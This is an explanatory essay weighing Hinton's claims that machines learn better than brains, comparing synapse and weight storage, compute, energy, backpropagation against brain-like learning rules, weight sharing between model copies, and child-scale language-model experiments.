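The best-known measurement suggests that a synapse holds at least as much information as a weight. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. They looked for places where one neuron's output fibre touched the same branch of another neuron twice. Two such synapses have been through the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse. The pairs were nearly identical, with a typical variation of about 8%. The largest synapse in the block was 60 times the size of the smallest, and with so little variation, that range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since a synapse's size is closely correlated with its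 strength, it can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

The number rests on 17 pairs from three rats, and other studies support both higher and lower values. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used data from several mammals, including people, on dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where most excitatory synapses sit. They found 2 to 3 bits in the spines' volume and surface area, and 4 to 5 bits in their length. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* modelled synapse size in the visual cortex of mice as the sum of a two-state part and a continuous part. Paired synapses tended to match in the two-state part but not in the continuous part. If the continuous part is mostly random drift, learning may have set only the two-state part, which holds at most 1 bit.

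A synapse can also store information by its location. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the places where a new synapse could have grown as well as the strengths it could have. If there were 1,000 possible places, the synapse's location could store about 10 bits. Weights in most artificial networks cannot store information this way because the wiring is fixed in advance and only the strengths change.

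The 4.7 bits per synapse and the 2 to 3.6 bits per weight measure different things. The synapse figure is based on the number of states a synapse can be in. By the same method, a weight stored as a 16-digit binary number would hold 16 bits. The weight figure is how much researchers could get back out of a trained model, and no one has done the equivalent for a brain. Still, lack of room cannot explain the low human figure. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold 470 trillion bits, or 470,000 times what Landauer thought people remember. Even at 1 bit each, they could hold 100,000 times his estimate.

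Comparing whole neurons with artificial units raises a similar problem. The units are based on what neuroscientists knew about neurons in the 1950s, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large a network it would take to imitate one real neuron. They fed realistic input patterns to a detailed computer simulation of a large cortical neuron and trained networks to predict its output. An accurate imitation needed a network with seven layers.

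The experiment does not really support the conclusion, which people sometimes reach by multiplying out its result, that the brain is equivalent to a vastly larger artificial network than its synapse count suggests. Some of the seven layers were needed only because ordinary artificial units are poorly suited to imitating a neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a unit designed around the features of a cortical cell, including branches and slowly fading memory, which learned to imitate a similarly detailed simulation efficiently. More importantly for Hinton's argument, if every neuron of a given type has the same complex machinery, that machinery adds computing power but stores nothing the brain has learned.

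### How much experience each connection gets

The strongest reason to doubt Hinton's conclusion is his own point that brains and artificial networks solve different problems. He used almost the same numbers to make that point in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), a conversation from the year before he changed his mind, and he later repeated it on StarTalk.

Hinton started with the number of fixations in a lifetime, which he put at 5 to 10 billion. A fixation is the brief rest after each jump of the eyes, and it gives the brain one new picture to learn from. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain has at least 10,000 for each fixation, or at least 1,000 counting only the 10 trillion that he guessed are involved in vision.

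Language models are at the other extreme. They are trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a trillion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens has ten tokens per weight, and smaller models often have far more. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

So the larger model has ten tokens per connection, and the brain has a ten-thousandth of a fixation, or single glance, per connection. The two units are not really comparable, since a picture contains much more than a word. But to make up the difference, the brain would have to learn as much from one glance as the model learns from 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

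Hinton's explanation was that animals can maintain connections more easily than they can gain experience. Keeping a synapse alive for a lifetime takes an animal less energy than making one eye fixation, he said, while gaining experience can get it killed. AI developers are in the opposite position, because text is plentiful but every extra weight adds to the cost of training and running the model.

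Hinton illustrated the difference with translation. A network with a few billion weights can translate moderately well among 50 languages. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about a billion synapses, and the smallest volume that a typical brain scan can pick out is around eight cubic millimetres. Even allowing for sparser human tissue, that volume should hold well over a billion connections, roughly enough for the network. Hinton would be surprised to find a person's knowledge of 50 languages in such a small spot, and he concluded that the brain packs information less tightly than the network does. This was an educated guess, because he had no scans of anyone who speaks 50 languages. It does fit the estimates from Landauer's work.

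In 2022 he took dense packing as a sign that the brain does not use backpropagation, because it has a different problem to solve. By 2023 he saw it as a sign that backpropagation may be better than the brain's learning procedure. The numbers support the earlier reading. To store 2 bits in each of its 100 trillion synapses over a lifetime of 2.5 billion seconds, a brain would have to retain 80,000 bits every second, asleep or awake. Landauer's subjects retained about 2 bits per second while concentrating. Even with an excellent learning procedure, the brain would store little knowledge per connection, because it has so many connections and so little time.

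A fairer test of the learning procedure is how much a system retains from a given amount of experience, and this changes the ranking. Someone who reads four words a second and retains 2 bits a second keeps about half a bit per word. A model that fills a trillion weights at 2 bits each from 10 trillion tokens keeps a fifth of a bit per token. The model with 8 billion weights keeps about a thousandth of a bit. These ratios are rough, and somewhat unfair to the models, because their training text is very repetitive and their weights can hold only so much, but they don't support the idea that models retain more of what they read than people do.

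None of this proves that the brain's learning procedure is better than backpropagation when experience is limited. Hinton tested backpropagation under brain-like conditions by training a network with about half a billion weights on the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. This gave the network roughly as many connections per example as the brain has per fixation. It quickly stopped making errors on its training examples and still worked, so backpropagation can at least cope with a surplus of connections. Only experiments can show whether it can learn as much from a few examples as a person does.

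### How much computation the brain does

Some of the same uncertainties affect estimates of the brain's computing power. One common method starts from the synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, its signal passes through all of its outgoing synapses, and a computer imitating the brain would have to do some arithmetic for each. The total is

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal.

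If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 10 signals a second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to imitate, then imitating them all takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Of these inputs, only the synapse count is based on much measurement, and even that is uncertain. Moravec's extrapolation from the retina gives 10¹³, the bottom of the range. If neurons are as complicated as Beniaguev and colleagues' work suggests, the true figure could be near the top of the range or above it. If many signals make no difference to what a person thinks or does, a computer could match the person with fewer operations.

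The computation in a training run is easier to work out. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for every token: two to make the prediction, and about four for backpropagation to work out the corrections. For a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens that makes

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, in which the brain would perform between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the model therefore takes somewhere between 1 and 10,000 times as much computation as the brain does in those 20 years. The model with 8 billion weights needed about 7 × 10²³ operations, in the middle of the brain's range. The range is too wide to say with confidence whether the brain or the model learns more from a given amount of computation.

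Many developers also avoid using every weight for every token. A "mixture of experts" divides part of the network into sections and sends each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 sections that used 8.8% of its weights at a time. An ordinary network of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as many facts. A trillion-weight mixture of experts like theirs could need less than a tenth of the computation above.

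### Energy

The brain's advantage is much clearer in energy use, at least while each is learning. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so over 20 years (about 175,000 hours) it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

Developers rarely publish how much energy it took to train a frontier model, but the operation count allows a rough estimate. If the chips perform half a trillion useful operations per joule of electricity, a round figure for recent data-centre hardware, then 6 × 10²⁵ operations take 1.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 33 million kilowatt-hours. That is more than 9,000 times what the brain uses while growing up. A mixture of experts could reduce the total by a factor of ten, while cooling, failed runs and a larger model would increase it. A three-month run would draw about 15 megawatts throughout, as much as 750,000 brains. This power demand helps explain why Hinton thinks evolution could never have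 produced such a system.

After training, the comparison depends on the task. Predicting each token takes about two operations per weight, so a trillion-weight model uses about 4 joules per token on the same assumptions. A 500-token answer, a page or so of text, uses 2,000 joules, enough to run a brain for 100 seconds. Few people can write a decent page that quickly. If a person takes 15 minutes, their brain uses 18,000 joules, nine times as much as the model.

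That result is fragile, because chips usually work less efficiently when they are writing an answer for one user than when they are training. At a tenth of the efficiency, the model and the writer use about the same energy to produce the page. Models that reason at length before answering can also generate a hundred times as many tokens as they finally show. At 50,000 tokens, the answer uses as much energy as a brain does in almost three hours, which is worthwhile for a hard proof but very wasteful for a simple question. The brain uses far less energy than the model on anything that people do at a glance. Recognising a friend takes perhaps half a second and 10 joules, enough for the model to produce two or three tokens.

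Divided among 100 million users, the 33 million kilowatt-hours used in training comes to a third of a kilowatt-hour each, enough to run a brain for about 17 hours. With fewer than 10,000 users, each share would already match the energy one brain uses over a 20-year upbringing. A trained network can be copied without further training, whereas every new doctor or translator has to go through the 20 years again.

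Still, the two totals cover different things. The brain's 3,500 kilowatt-hours cover learning to walk, see, talk and get along with other people, as well as keeping the person alive. And when a person has a chatbot write a page, their brain goes on using 20 watts during the quarter of an hour saved, so the chatbot's electricity is additional.

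## How each learns, and how knowledge passes between copies

Hinton thinks machines learn better than people, partly because of how knowledge gets into their connections. They learn by backpropagation, and identical copies can pool what they learn.

### Backpropagation on a network with three weights

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a bear to explain how networks correct mistakes. When the bear sees a river, it expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water, perhaps because of an ear injury, so it has to correct its expectation of the sound and keep its expectation of the smell.

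A very small network can stand in for the bear. One input unit represents the sight of the river. It feeds a single hidden unit, which feeds two output units, one for the sound and one for the smell. The network has three weights: *u* from the sight to the hidden unit, *a* from the hidden unit to the sound, and *b* from the hidden unit to the smell. All three start at 1, and for simplicity each unit just passes on the sum of its weighted inputs. One round of learning takes four steps:

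1. In the forward pass, the network makes its prediction. The input is 1, so the hidden unit's value is 1 × *u* = 1, the sound is 1 × *a* = 1 and the smell is 1 × *b* = 1.
2. The program measures the error. The right answers were 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, and half the sum of the squared differences is *L* = ½[(1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)²] = 0.5.
3. In the backward pass, the program works out how fast *L* would change with each weight. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which effects along a path multiply. For *a*, the rate is the error in the sound times the hidden unit's value, or (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. For *b*, it is (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. The weight *u* affects both outputs, so the program adds up the two paths: [(1 − 0) × *a* + (1 − 1) × *b*] × 1 = 1.
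4. The program moves each weight a little way against its rate. With a step size of 0.2, *u* and *a* fall to 0.8, and *b* stays at 1.

The network now predicts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the sound and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the smell, and *L* has fallen to about 0.22. But the prediction for the smell, which was right before, is now wrong, because the program lowered *u* to correct the sound and the prediction for the smell also depends on *u*. Researchers call this damage interference, and further rounds would repair it.

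The same four steps work in a network with a trillion weights. Backpropagation computes all trillion rates in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Without it, a program could change one weight at a time and see whether the error falls, but a single update would take a trillion forward passes.

### Why a brain could not easily do this

In the third step, the program multiplied the error in the sound by *a*, the same weight that carried the signal forward. A computer can look that weight up. A synapse mostly carries signals one way, so a brain would need a second connection running back from the sound to the hidden unit, whose strength always matched that of the first. Song and colleagues point out that the two strengths could come to match by themselves if both connections always changed by the same amount and their old strengths gradually faded.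 They add that learning can also work without an exact match.

Timing is another problem. The program finishes its prediction before it starts correcting, and it stores every unit's value from the forward pass because calculating the rates requires them. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists the separate phases and the stored activity among the features hard to find in biology. Neurons must constantly process new input, and error signals change the activity that the neurons would need to store.

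The timing problem is worse when learning from sequences such as video. A network that does this with the usual form of backpropagation stores its activity at every moment and then works backwards through the whole sequence. In his 2022 conversation for AIhub, Hinton said this was incompatible with processing what the eyes see in real time, and he ruled out the brain doing it. He was less certain about backpropagation in general. He said biology could surely build something that does backpropagation, since it can turn a stem cell into an eyeball or a tooth, but he doubted that it had.

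Brains do broadcast single signals, such as bursts of dopamine, to large groups of neurons when something goes well or badly. This avoids all these difficulties, but it is an inefficient way to learn. In the bear's network, a single signal meaning "worse than expected" would not distinguish *a*, which has to change, from *b*, which does not.

### Learning from differences in activity

In 2020 Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues proposed a way around some of these problems. They suggested that feedback connections in the cortex change neurons' activity, and that the difference between a neuron's activity with and without feedback can serve as an approximate error signal. That difference is available at the neuron itself, so the feedback connections need not carry the errors directly.

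Equilibrium propagation is a procedure of this kind. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes it in detail. The network first settles on a prediction. The procedure then nudges the outputs slightly towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two states.

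In the bear's network, a nudge of strength 0.01 makes the hidden unit settle at about 0.990 instead of 1. Dividing the resulting weight changes by 0.01 gives −0.97 for *u*, −0.97 for *a* and +0.01 for *b*. Backpropagation gave −1, −1 and 0, and a smaller nudge would give results closer to these. Each connection uses only information from the units next to it, but this version needs feedback connections that match the forward ones.

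Other researchers have designed versions that look more like real cortex. The circuit in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* learns continuously, with no separate phases. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback to a neuron's branches triggers bursts of activity that change its synapses. A model built on this theory learned to recognise complex images. These simulations show that a cortex-like circuit could learn this way, but not whether any animal's cortex does.

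### Teaching signals in mice

Experiments have begun to look for such signals directly. The main obstacle is that when an animal learns a natural skill, nobody knows whether a particular neuron should become more or less active. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by inventing a skill. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. The mouse got a sugary drink when the pattern reached the target. All six mice learned the task.

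While the mice learned, the researchers recorded each neuron near its cell body and far out on its dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. Feedback from other parts of the cortex arrives mainly at the far end. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the outer dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than their cell bodies would predict, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. When the pattern was turning away, the relationship reversed. A single broadcast signal would have pushed both groups in the same direction. When the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten the outer dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

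Nature published the study in February 2026. Its senior researcher, Mark Harnett, called it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. But the signals are faint. A program that read them before the outcome of an attempt could tell successes from failures 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. Francioni and colleagues also say they do not yet know how far the signals change synapses rather than help the neurons perform the task in the moment. Quietening the dendrites would interfere with both effects.

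The result is good evidence against the view that the cortex learns only from broadcast signals. It is much weaker evidence for backpropagation, because several other procedures also give each neuron its own signal. The mice's signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, while classical backpropagation uses the error itself.

### A brain-like rule with less interference

Song and colleagues doubt that the brain approximates backpropagation. They propose that it instead uses prospective configuration, in which neurons first move to the activity they should have had and the connections then change to make that activity permanent.

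Their main example is the predictive coding network, in which each unit tries to match what its neighbours predict for it. In the bear's case, the network holds the input at 1 and both outputs at their true values, 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. The hidden unit's value *h* then moves to wherever the total mismatch is smallest:

½[(*h* − 1)² + (0 − *h*)² + (1 − *h*)²]

The minimum is at *h* = 2/3. At that value the network would have predicted too little smell, so the procedure strengthens *b* while it weakens *u* and *a*. The increase in *b* makes up for most of the damage that the fall in *u* would do. With the same step size of 0.2, the two procedures give these results after one update:

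| | Sound (should be 0) | Smell (should be 1) | Error *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Backpropagation reduced the total error more in this one step, but it lost 0.56 units of the correct prediction for every unit of progress on the wrong one, compared with 0.17 for prospective configuration. The two procedures are closely related: nudging this network's outputs slightly gives almost exactly the same changes as backpropagation, and holding them firmly at the right answer gives prospective configuration.

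Song and colleagues compared the procedures on a range of larger problems, choosing the best step size for each. Most of the tests used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small training images of clothes in ten categories, and networks with four layers and only 32 units in each hidden layer. Prospective configuration did better when the network had to learn from one image at a time, when it had few images of each category, and when it switched back and forth between two sets of five categories. Its advantage was especially large when the researchers kept reshuffling the labels of half the categories, so that the network had to replace some of its knowledge and preserve the rest. Prospective configuration also did better at sorting colour photographs into ten categories and on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

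Most of these gaps appear as curves on graphs, without a single figure for the size of the advantage. The researchers deliberately kept the clothing networks small, because large ones exceed 95% accuracy with either procedure and leave no room for a difference. The brain has a great surplus of connections for the amount of experience it gets, so an advantage that shows up when connections are scarce might be smaller there. But a large network could still learn faster with one procedure even if both reach the same final accuracy.

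The proposal also fits some puzzling behaviour in people. In an experiment that Song and colleagues reanalysed, 24 people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the opposite way on a red one. Later, the experimenters sometimes combined the red background with the force previously paired with blue. This changed how people moved the next time they saw *blue*, as if the force alone had reminded them of the blue situation. A small network with prospective configuration behaved in the same way, because the force activated its hidden unit for blue. With backpropagation, a hidden unit that was inactive during the prediction could not learn. The network had only six connections and the researchers fitted its settings to the data, so the result shows that the principle can explain the behaviour, for which other explanations already existed.

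### How far the alternatives scale

Until recently, predictive coding worked well only in small or shallow networks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that the standard version matched backpropagation in shallow networks but did badly in deeper ones. Modified versions closed most of the gap. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks.

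Kerjan and colleagues went much further in 2026, training a ten-layer predictive coding network on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, against 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. That is impressive for a procedure reputed to work only on toy problems. But it does not support the claim that brain-like learning is better, because the researchers nudged the outputs gently, which approximates backpropagation. In their preliminary tests on a shrunken version of ImageNet, nudging clearly beat setting the outputs directly, the method closer to what Song and colleagues recommend.

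Language models are a much larger step. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis, treats ImageNet as the main challenge and mentions models trained on trillions of tokens only as something further off. Prospective configuration is also slow on ordinary computers. In most of Song and colleagues' tests, the network needed about 60 rounds of settling before each weight change. For now, Hinton is right that backpropagation scales better than its rivals, at least on existing machines. Nobody knows how well the brain's own procedure would learn from a trillion words.

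### Mortal computation and its opposite

The slow settling might not matter on an analog machine, where springs, currents or voltages would settle by themselves. Kerjan and colleagues list small physical networks that have already learned this way, including some made of electrical resistors. These are examples of what Hinton calls mortal computation, in which what a machine has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

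Connection strengths copied from one such machine to another would not work as well, because the machines' parts differ slightly. These differences also make backpropagation difficult, because the chain rule requires an accurate description of how each part affects the next. In CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton concludes that such hardware needs a learning procedure that can use the parts without having a good model of them.

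In digital computation, by contrast, the same weights work on any suitable computer. Hinton calls such a model immortal, although it lasts only as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

Brains are mortal in this sense. Copying the strengths of a teacher's synapses into a student's brain wouldn't improve the student's French, even if someone could measure them all, because the student's neurons have different shapes and connections. The student has to watch or listen to the teacher and adjust until the results are similar. Digital networks can learn the same way, by training on each other's outputs. Hinton describes this kind of education as slow and painful, and thinks identical digital copies have a much better way to share knowledge.

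### How copies pool what they learn

Hinton told the BBC that knowledge passes between copies of an AI "as if you had 10,000 people" and whenever one learned something, all the others automatically knew it (Taylor, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*).

Copies of a model can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Suppose two copies start with a weight at 1.00 and read different texts. One copy's weight moves to 0.90 and the other's to 1.04. The changes are −0.10 and +0.04, which average to −0.03, so both copies continue from 0.97. The program does this for every weight, and each copy gets a share of what the other learned without reading the other's text.

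In the standard method of training a large model on many machines, the copies combine their changes after every step. In DiLoCo, a method that needs less communication, each copy trains alone on its own data for perhaps hundreds of steps before the copies merge. An additional rule then uses the average change to update the shared weights, which works much better than plain averaging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version in which the copies don't have to keep pace with one another. A copy that stalls receives the updates it missed and continues. The team found that models trained this way performed about as well as those trained by the standard method.

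### A trillion weight changes against a sentence

Hinton likes to compare the amount of information that copies and people can exchange. If a model has a trillion weights and the program sends each change as a 16-digit binary number, one exchange carries

10¹² × 16 = 16 trillion bits.

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, which is reasonable for 20 words at five bits each. The exchange is then 160 billion times as large as a sentence. Someone who spoke one such sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to convey that many bits.

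This overstates the difference, partly because copies do not need to send nearly so much data. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the traffic between two machines training a language model together. When the copies merged every 128 steps, a training method called DiLoCo sent 94 gigabytes in total. A compressed version sent 6.7 gigabytes, a fourteenth as much, with equally frequent merges. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 35.35 to 35.48. Standard training scored 34.13, so merging infrequently made predictions slightly worse, but most of the data sent in each merge was unnecessary.

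The savings from merging less often are larger. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites savings of up to 500-fold for models of up to 10 billion weights, but warns that researchers have mostly checked how well the resulting models predict text, and less often how well they perform real tasks. There is also a limit to how long copies can work apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that they drift in different directions, so the average of their changes becomes a poorer guide to what a single, closely coordinated model would have learned.

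The more basic mistake is to treat the bits sent as knowledge gained. The storage figures from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments allow a rough correction. At 2 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model finishes training with about 2 trillion bits of facts. If it reads 10 trillion tokens and each update covers 10 million of them, it needs a million updates. On average, then, an update adds

2 trillion ÷ 1 million = 2 million bits

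of lasting factual knowledge. With the standard method, the copies send 16 trillion bits to gain those 2 million. The batch of 10 million tokens is only an assumption, and facts are not all that a model learns, but the advantage over Hinton's sentence falls from 160 billion to about 20,000.

People also retain only part of what they hear. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a listener keeps about 10 bits of a five-second sentence, which raises the ratio to 200,000. But bits measure how hard a message is to guess, which has little to do with how useful it is. "Boil the water first" can save a village from cholera, and it can be that short because the listener already knows about water, pots and fires.

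### Sharing takes place in training

A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews objects that Hinton gives the public a false picture when he says that copies instantly share what they learn. People imagine chatbots in different data centres learning from every conversation and updating one another, which present-day language models do not do. If a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually because the program has stored text from earlier conversations and adds it to the model's input, without changing the model's weights.

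Copies of a model share what they have learned instantly only at the moment in training when they merge. When a user explains something to one copy of a chatbot, the other copies don't learn it. The company may later use the conversation to train a new version, but only after people and programs have filtered out jokes, mistakes and attempts to mislead the model.

Some of the commentary's other objections are weaker. One is that one copy's experience might lower a weight while another's raises it. Averaging deals with this, as it did when the two changes above came to −0.03, and examples often push a weight in opposite directions when training on a single machine too. Another objection is that two computers rarely get exactly the same result from a huge calculation. This is true, but copies in DiLoCo drift much further apart than rounding errors would take them, and merging still works.

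A single model can still absorb far more experience than a person can. Reading 10 trillion words at four words a second would take one person about 80,000 years without sleep. Thousands of machines can get through a similar amount of text in a few months, and every copy of the finished model benefits from all of it. A group of people can't share knowledge this way, because each person still has to learn what the others have read.

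Averaging weight changes spreads what the copies have learned, but it does not help any copy learn more from a given page. It also works only between copies with the same design and nearly the same weights. Two companies' models, like two people, cannot merge their weight changes, so they have to learn from each other's outputs. Sharing knowledge through language is slower, but it works between any two people who share a language, however different their brains are. Models also got most of their knowledge this way, by training on text that people wrote for one another.

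## Experiments on how much experience each needs

Children hear between 10 million and 100 million words by adolescence, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026). Comparisons often use the top of that range, about 100 million words by age 13. A large language model trains on perhaps 10 trillion words, 100,000 times as many.

That ratio is a poor guide to how much experience each one needs. A child hears "dog" while looking at a dog, often with an adult pointing at it, and can ask a question and get an answer. A word count omits this, so it understates the child's experience. Evolution may also have prepared children for speech, though hardly for reading, since writing is only about 5,000 years old. A model's text, meanwhile, covers law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which we don't expect a 13-year-old to know. A network might learn ordinary English from a small part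 of that text. To test this, researchers have trained networks on about as many words as a child hears.

### Networks on a child's ration of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on limited text, with a maximum of 10 million or 100 million words in its two main tracks. The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

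*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the leading entries with related studies. The best network scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Twenty paid adults, the human baseline, scored close to 90% individually and 96% when the testers pooled their answers. Several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. The best network therefore comes fairly close to human performance after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

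The network also had some help. Networks in the challenge usually trained on their text several times, and one made ten passes through 100 million words, a billion words in total. The organisers defended this by saying that people also go back to their memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues found no justification for treating the two as equivalent. The top scorer took two-thirds of its text from outside the challenge's collection, and only about a tenth of its total was speech addressed to children.

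The networks still failed to learn some kinds of grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, not the first. Children learn this although they seldom hear sentences that would teach it. GPT-2 networks, which have an older design, scored barely above chance on such questions, whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove his claim.

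The results show that how much data a network needs depends on its design. After training on 100 million words, GPT-2 scored 75% on BLiMP, 11 points below the best network, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. A child's advantage over one type of network therefore doesn't necessarily extend to others.

### What the transcripts leave out

The BabyLM collections mix child-directed speech with stories, film subtitles and encyclopedia articles. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, instead used speech that particular children had heard. Twenty English-speaking families had recorded video from their child's point of view when the child was between six months and three years old. The researchers trained small networks on the transcripts, some on one family's speech and others on several families' speech combined. They then tested the networks on grammar,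 word meaning and basic knowledge of the world, leaving out any test item with a word that the families had never used.

Grammar scores improved with more data. A GPT-2 network scored 55% on average after training on a single family's speech, about 142,000 tokens, and 67% after training on the speech of all twenty families, 2.8 million tokens. On a test of world knowledge, which involves choosing the more plausible of two continuations of a situation, the network scored 50%, the same as guessing, however many families' speech it was trained on. Scores on all the tests rose when the researchers used up to 200 million words of invented conversations with children, written by GPT-4.

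One likely reason is that families rarely describe what everyone in the room can see, such as a cup falling when it slips off the table. The invented conversations had to mention such things because the reader could not see them. The networks got only the words, so their failure is weak evidence that networks are bad at learning about the world from a child's experience. The transcripts are also short. Even all twenty families' speech together is no more than a child may hear in a few months or a couple of years.

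In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, two of the researchers, Feng and Frank (2026), trained separate small networks on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every child's network predicted speech from that home better than speech from the others. A simple program that counts runs of up to five words found nearly the same pattern of similarity between homes, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the networks were mostly picking up each household's vocabulary and stock phrases. In a separate check, Feng and Frank found that their standard training settings were usually not the best ones for so little text, so experiments like these may underestimate what a network can learn from it.

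### Why children speed up

A young child who has heard "book" thousands of times may still not say it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this acceleration in children and looked for it in language models. His data came from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. At least three times, each child's parents had filled in a checklist of the words the child could say.

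Earlier models of word learning treat each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls into the bucket, and when it is full the child knows the word. Frank's model lets the drops change size as the child gets older. It gives the odds that a child says a certain word as

log(odds) = *ξ* + *κ* log(*t*/18) + log *H* − *δ*

Here *t* is the child's age in months, *ξ* is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months, *H* is a constant for waking hours, and *δ* is the difficulty of the word. The exponent *κ* matters most because the odds grow in proportion to *t* raised to the power *κ*. If *κ* is 1, each hour of listening counts equally, and the odds double when the child's age doubles. If *κ* is more than 1, each hour counts for more than the one before, which is what Frank means by "accelerating".

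Frank's estimates of *κ* ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a one-year-old has one chance in a thousand of saying a particular word. With *κ* at 1, the chance at age two would be two in a thousand. With *κ* at 10.6, the odds grow by a factor of 2^10.6, or about 1,550, and the chance becomes 61%. Frank could distinguish this from learning at a constant rate because he had repeated word-by-word records of the same children. A fast-growing vocabulary would not have been enough evidence, since many words can be learned at about the same time even at a constant rate. The constant-rate version of the model fitted much worse and predicted that children would learn many early words only as teenagers.

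For comparison, he trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children. The largest set had 24 million words, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how well the networks predicted the words on the parents' checklist, both during a single training run and across 180 networks trained on different amounts of text. The exponent stayed close to 1 in both cases. Each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the error that training could still remove, whether the network had trained on 1 million words or 20 million.

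The two exponents are less directly comparable than they appear, because Frank measured whether children *say* a word and how well networks *predict* it. Age in his model also reflects more than listening time, since a two-year-old has a better memory, quicker hearing and more control of the tongue than a one-year-old. Some of the acceleration may come from these changes, which have no counterpart in a network of fixed size. Frank acknowledges that his statistical fit doesn't establish the cause.

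His other explanation is that children learn to learn. A child who knows "cup" and "spoon" and sees an adult ask for the "whisk" can work out which object the new word means. If this is a large part of the acceleration, children are building up knowledge that makes each later example more informative. Language models develop similar abilities, but Frank notes that they usually do so only after reading vastly more words than a child hears.

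### Hinton's reply

Hinton also appeals to priors in answering the charge that networks need too much data. At the MIT panel, which CBMM recorded, he objected that the old comparison was between an educated adult and an untrained network. In his view, the adult should be compared with a pretrained model. If both get the same new task, he said, there is "not nearly so much difference" between them.

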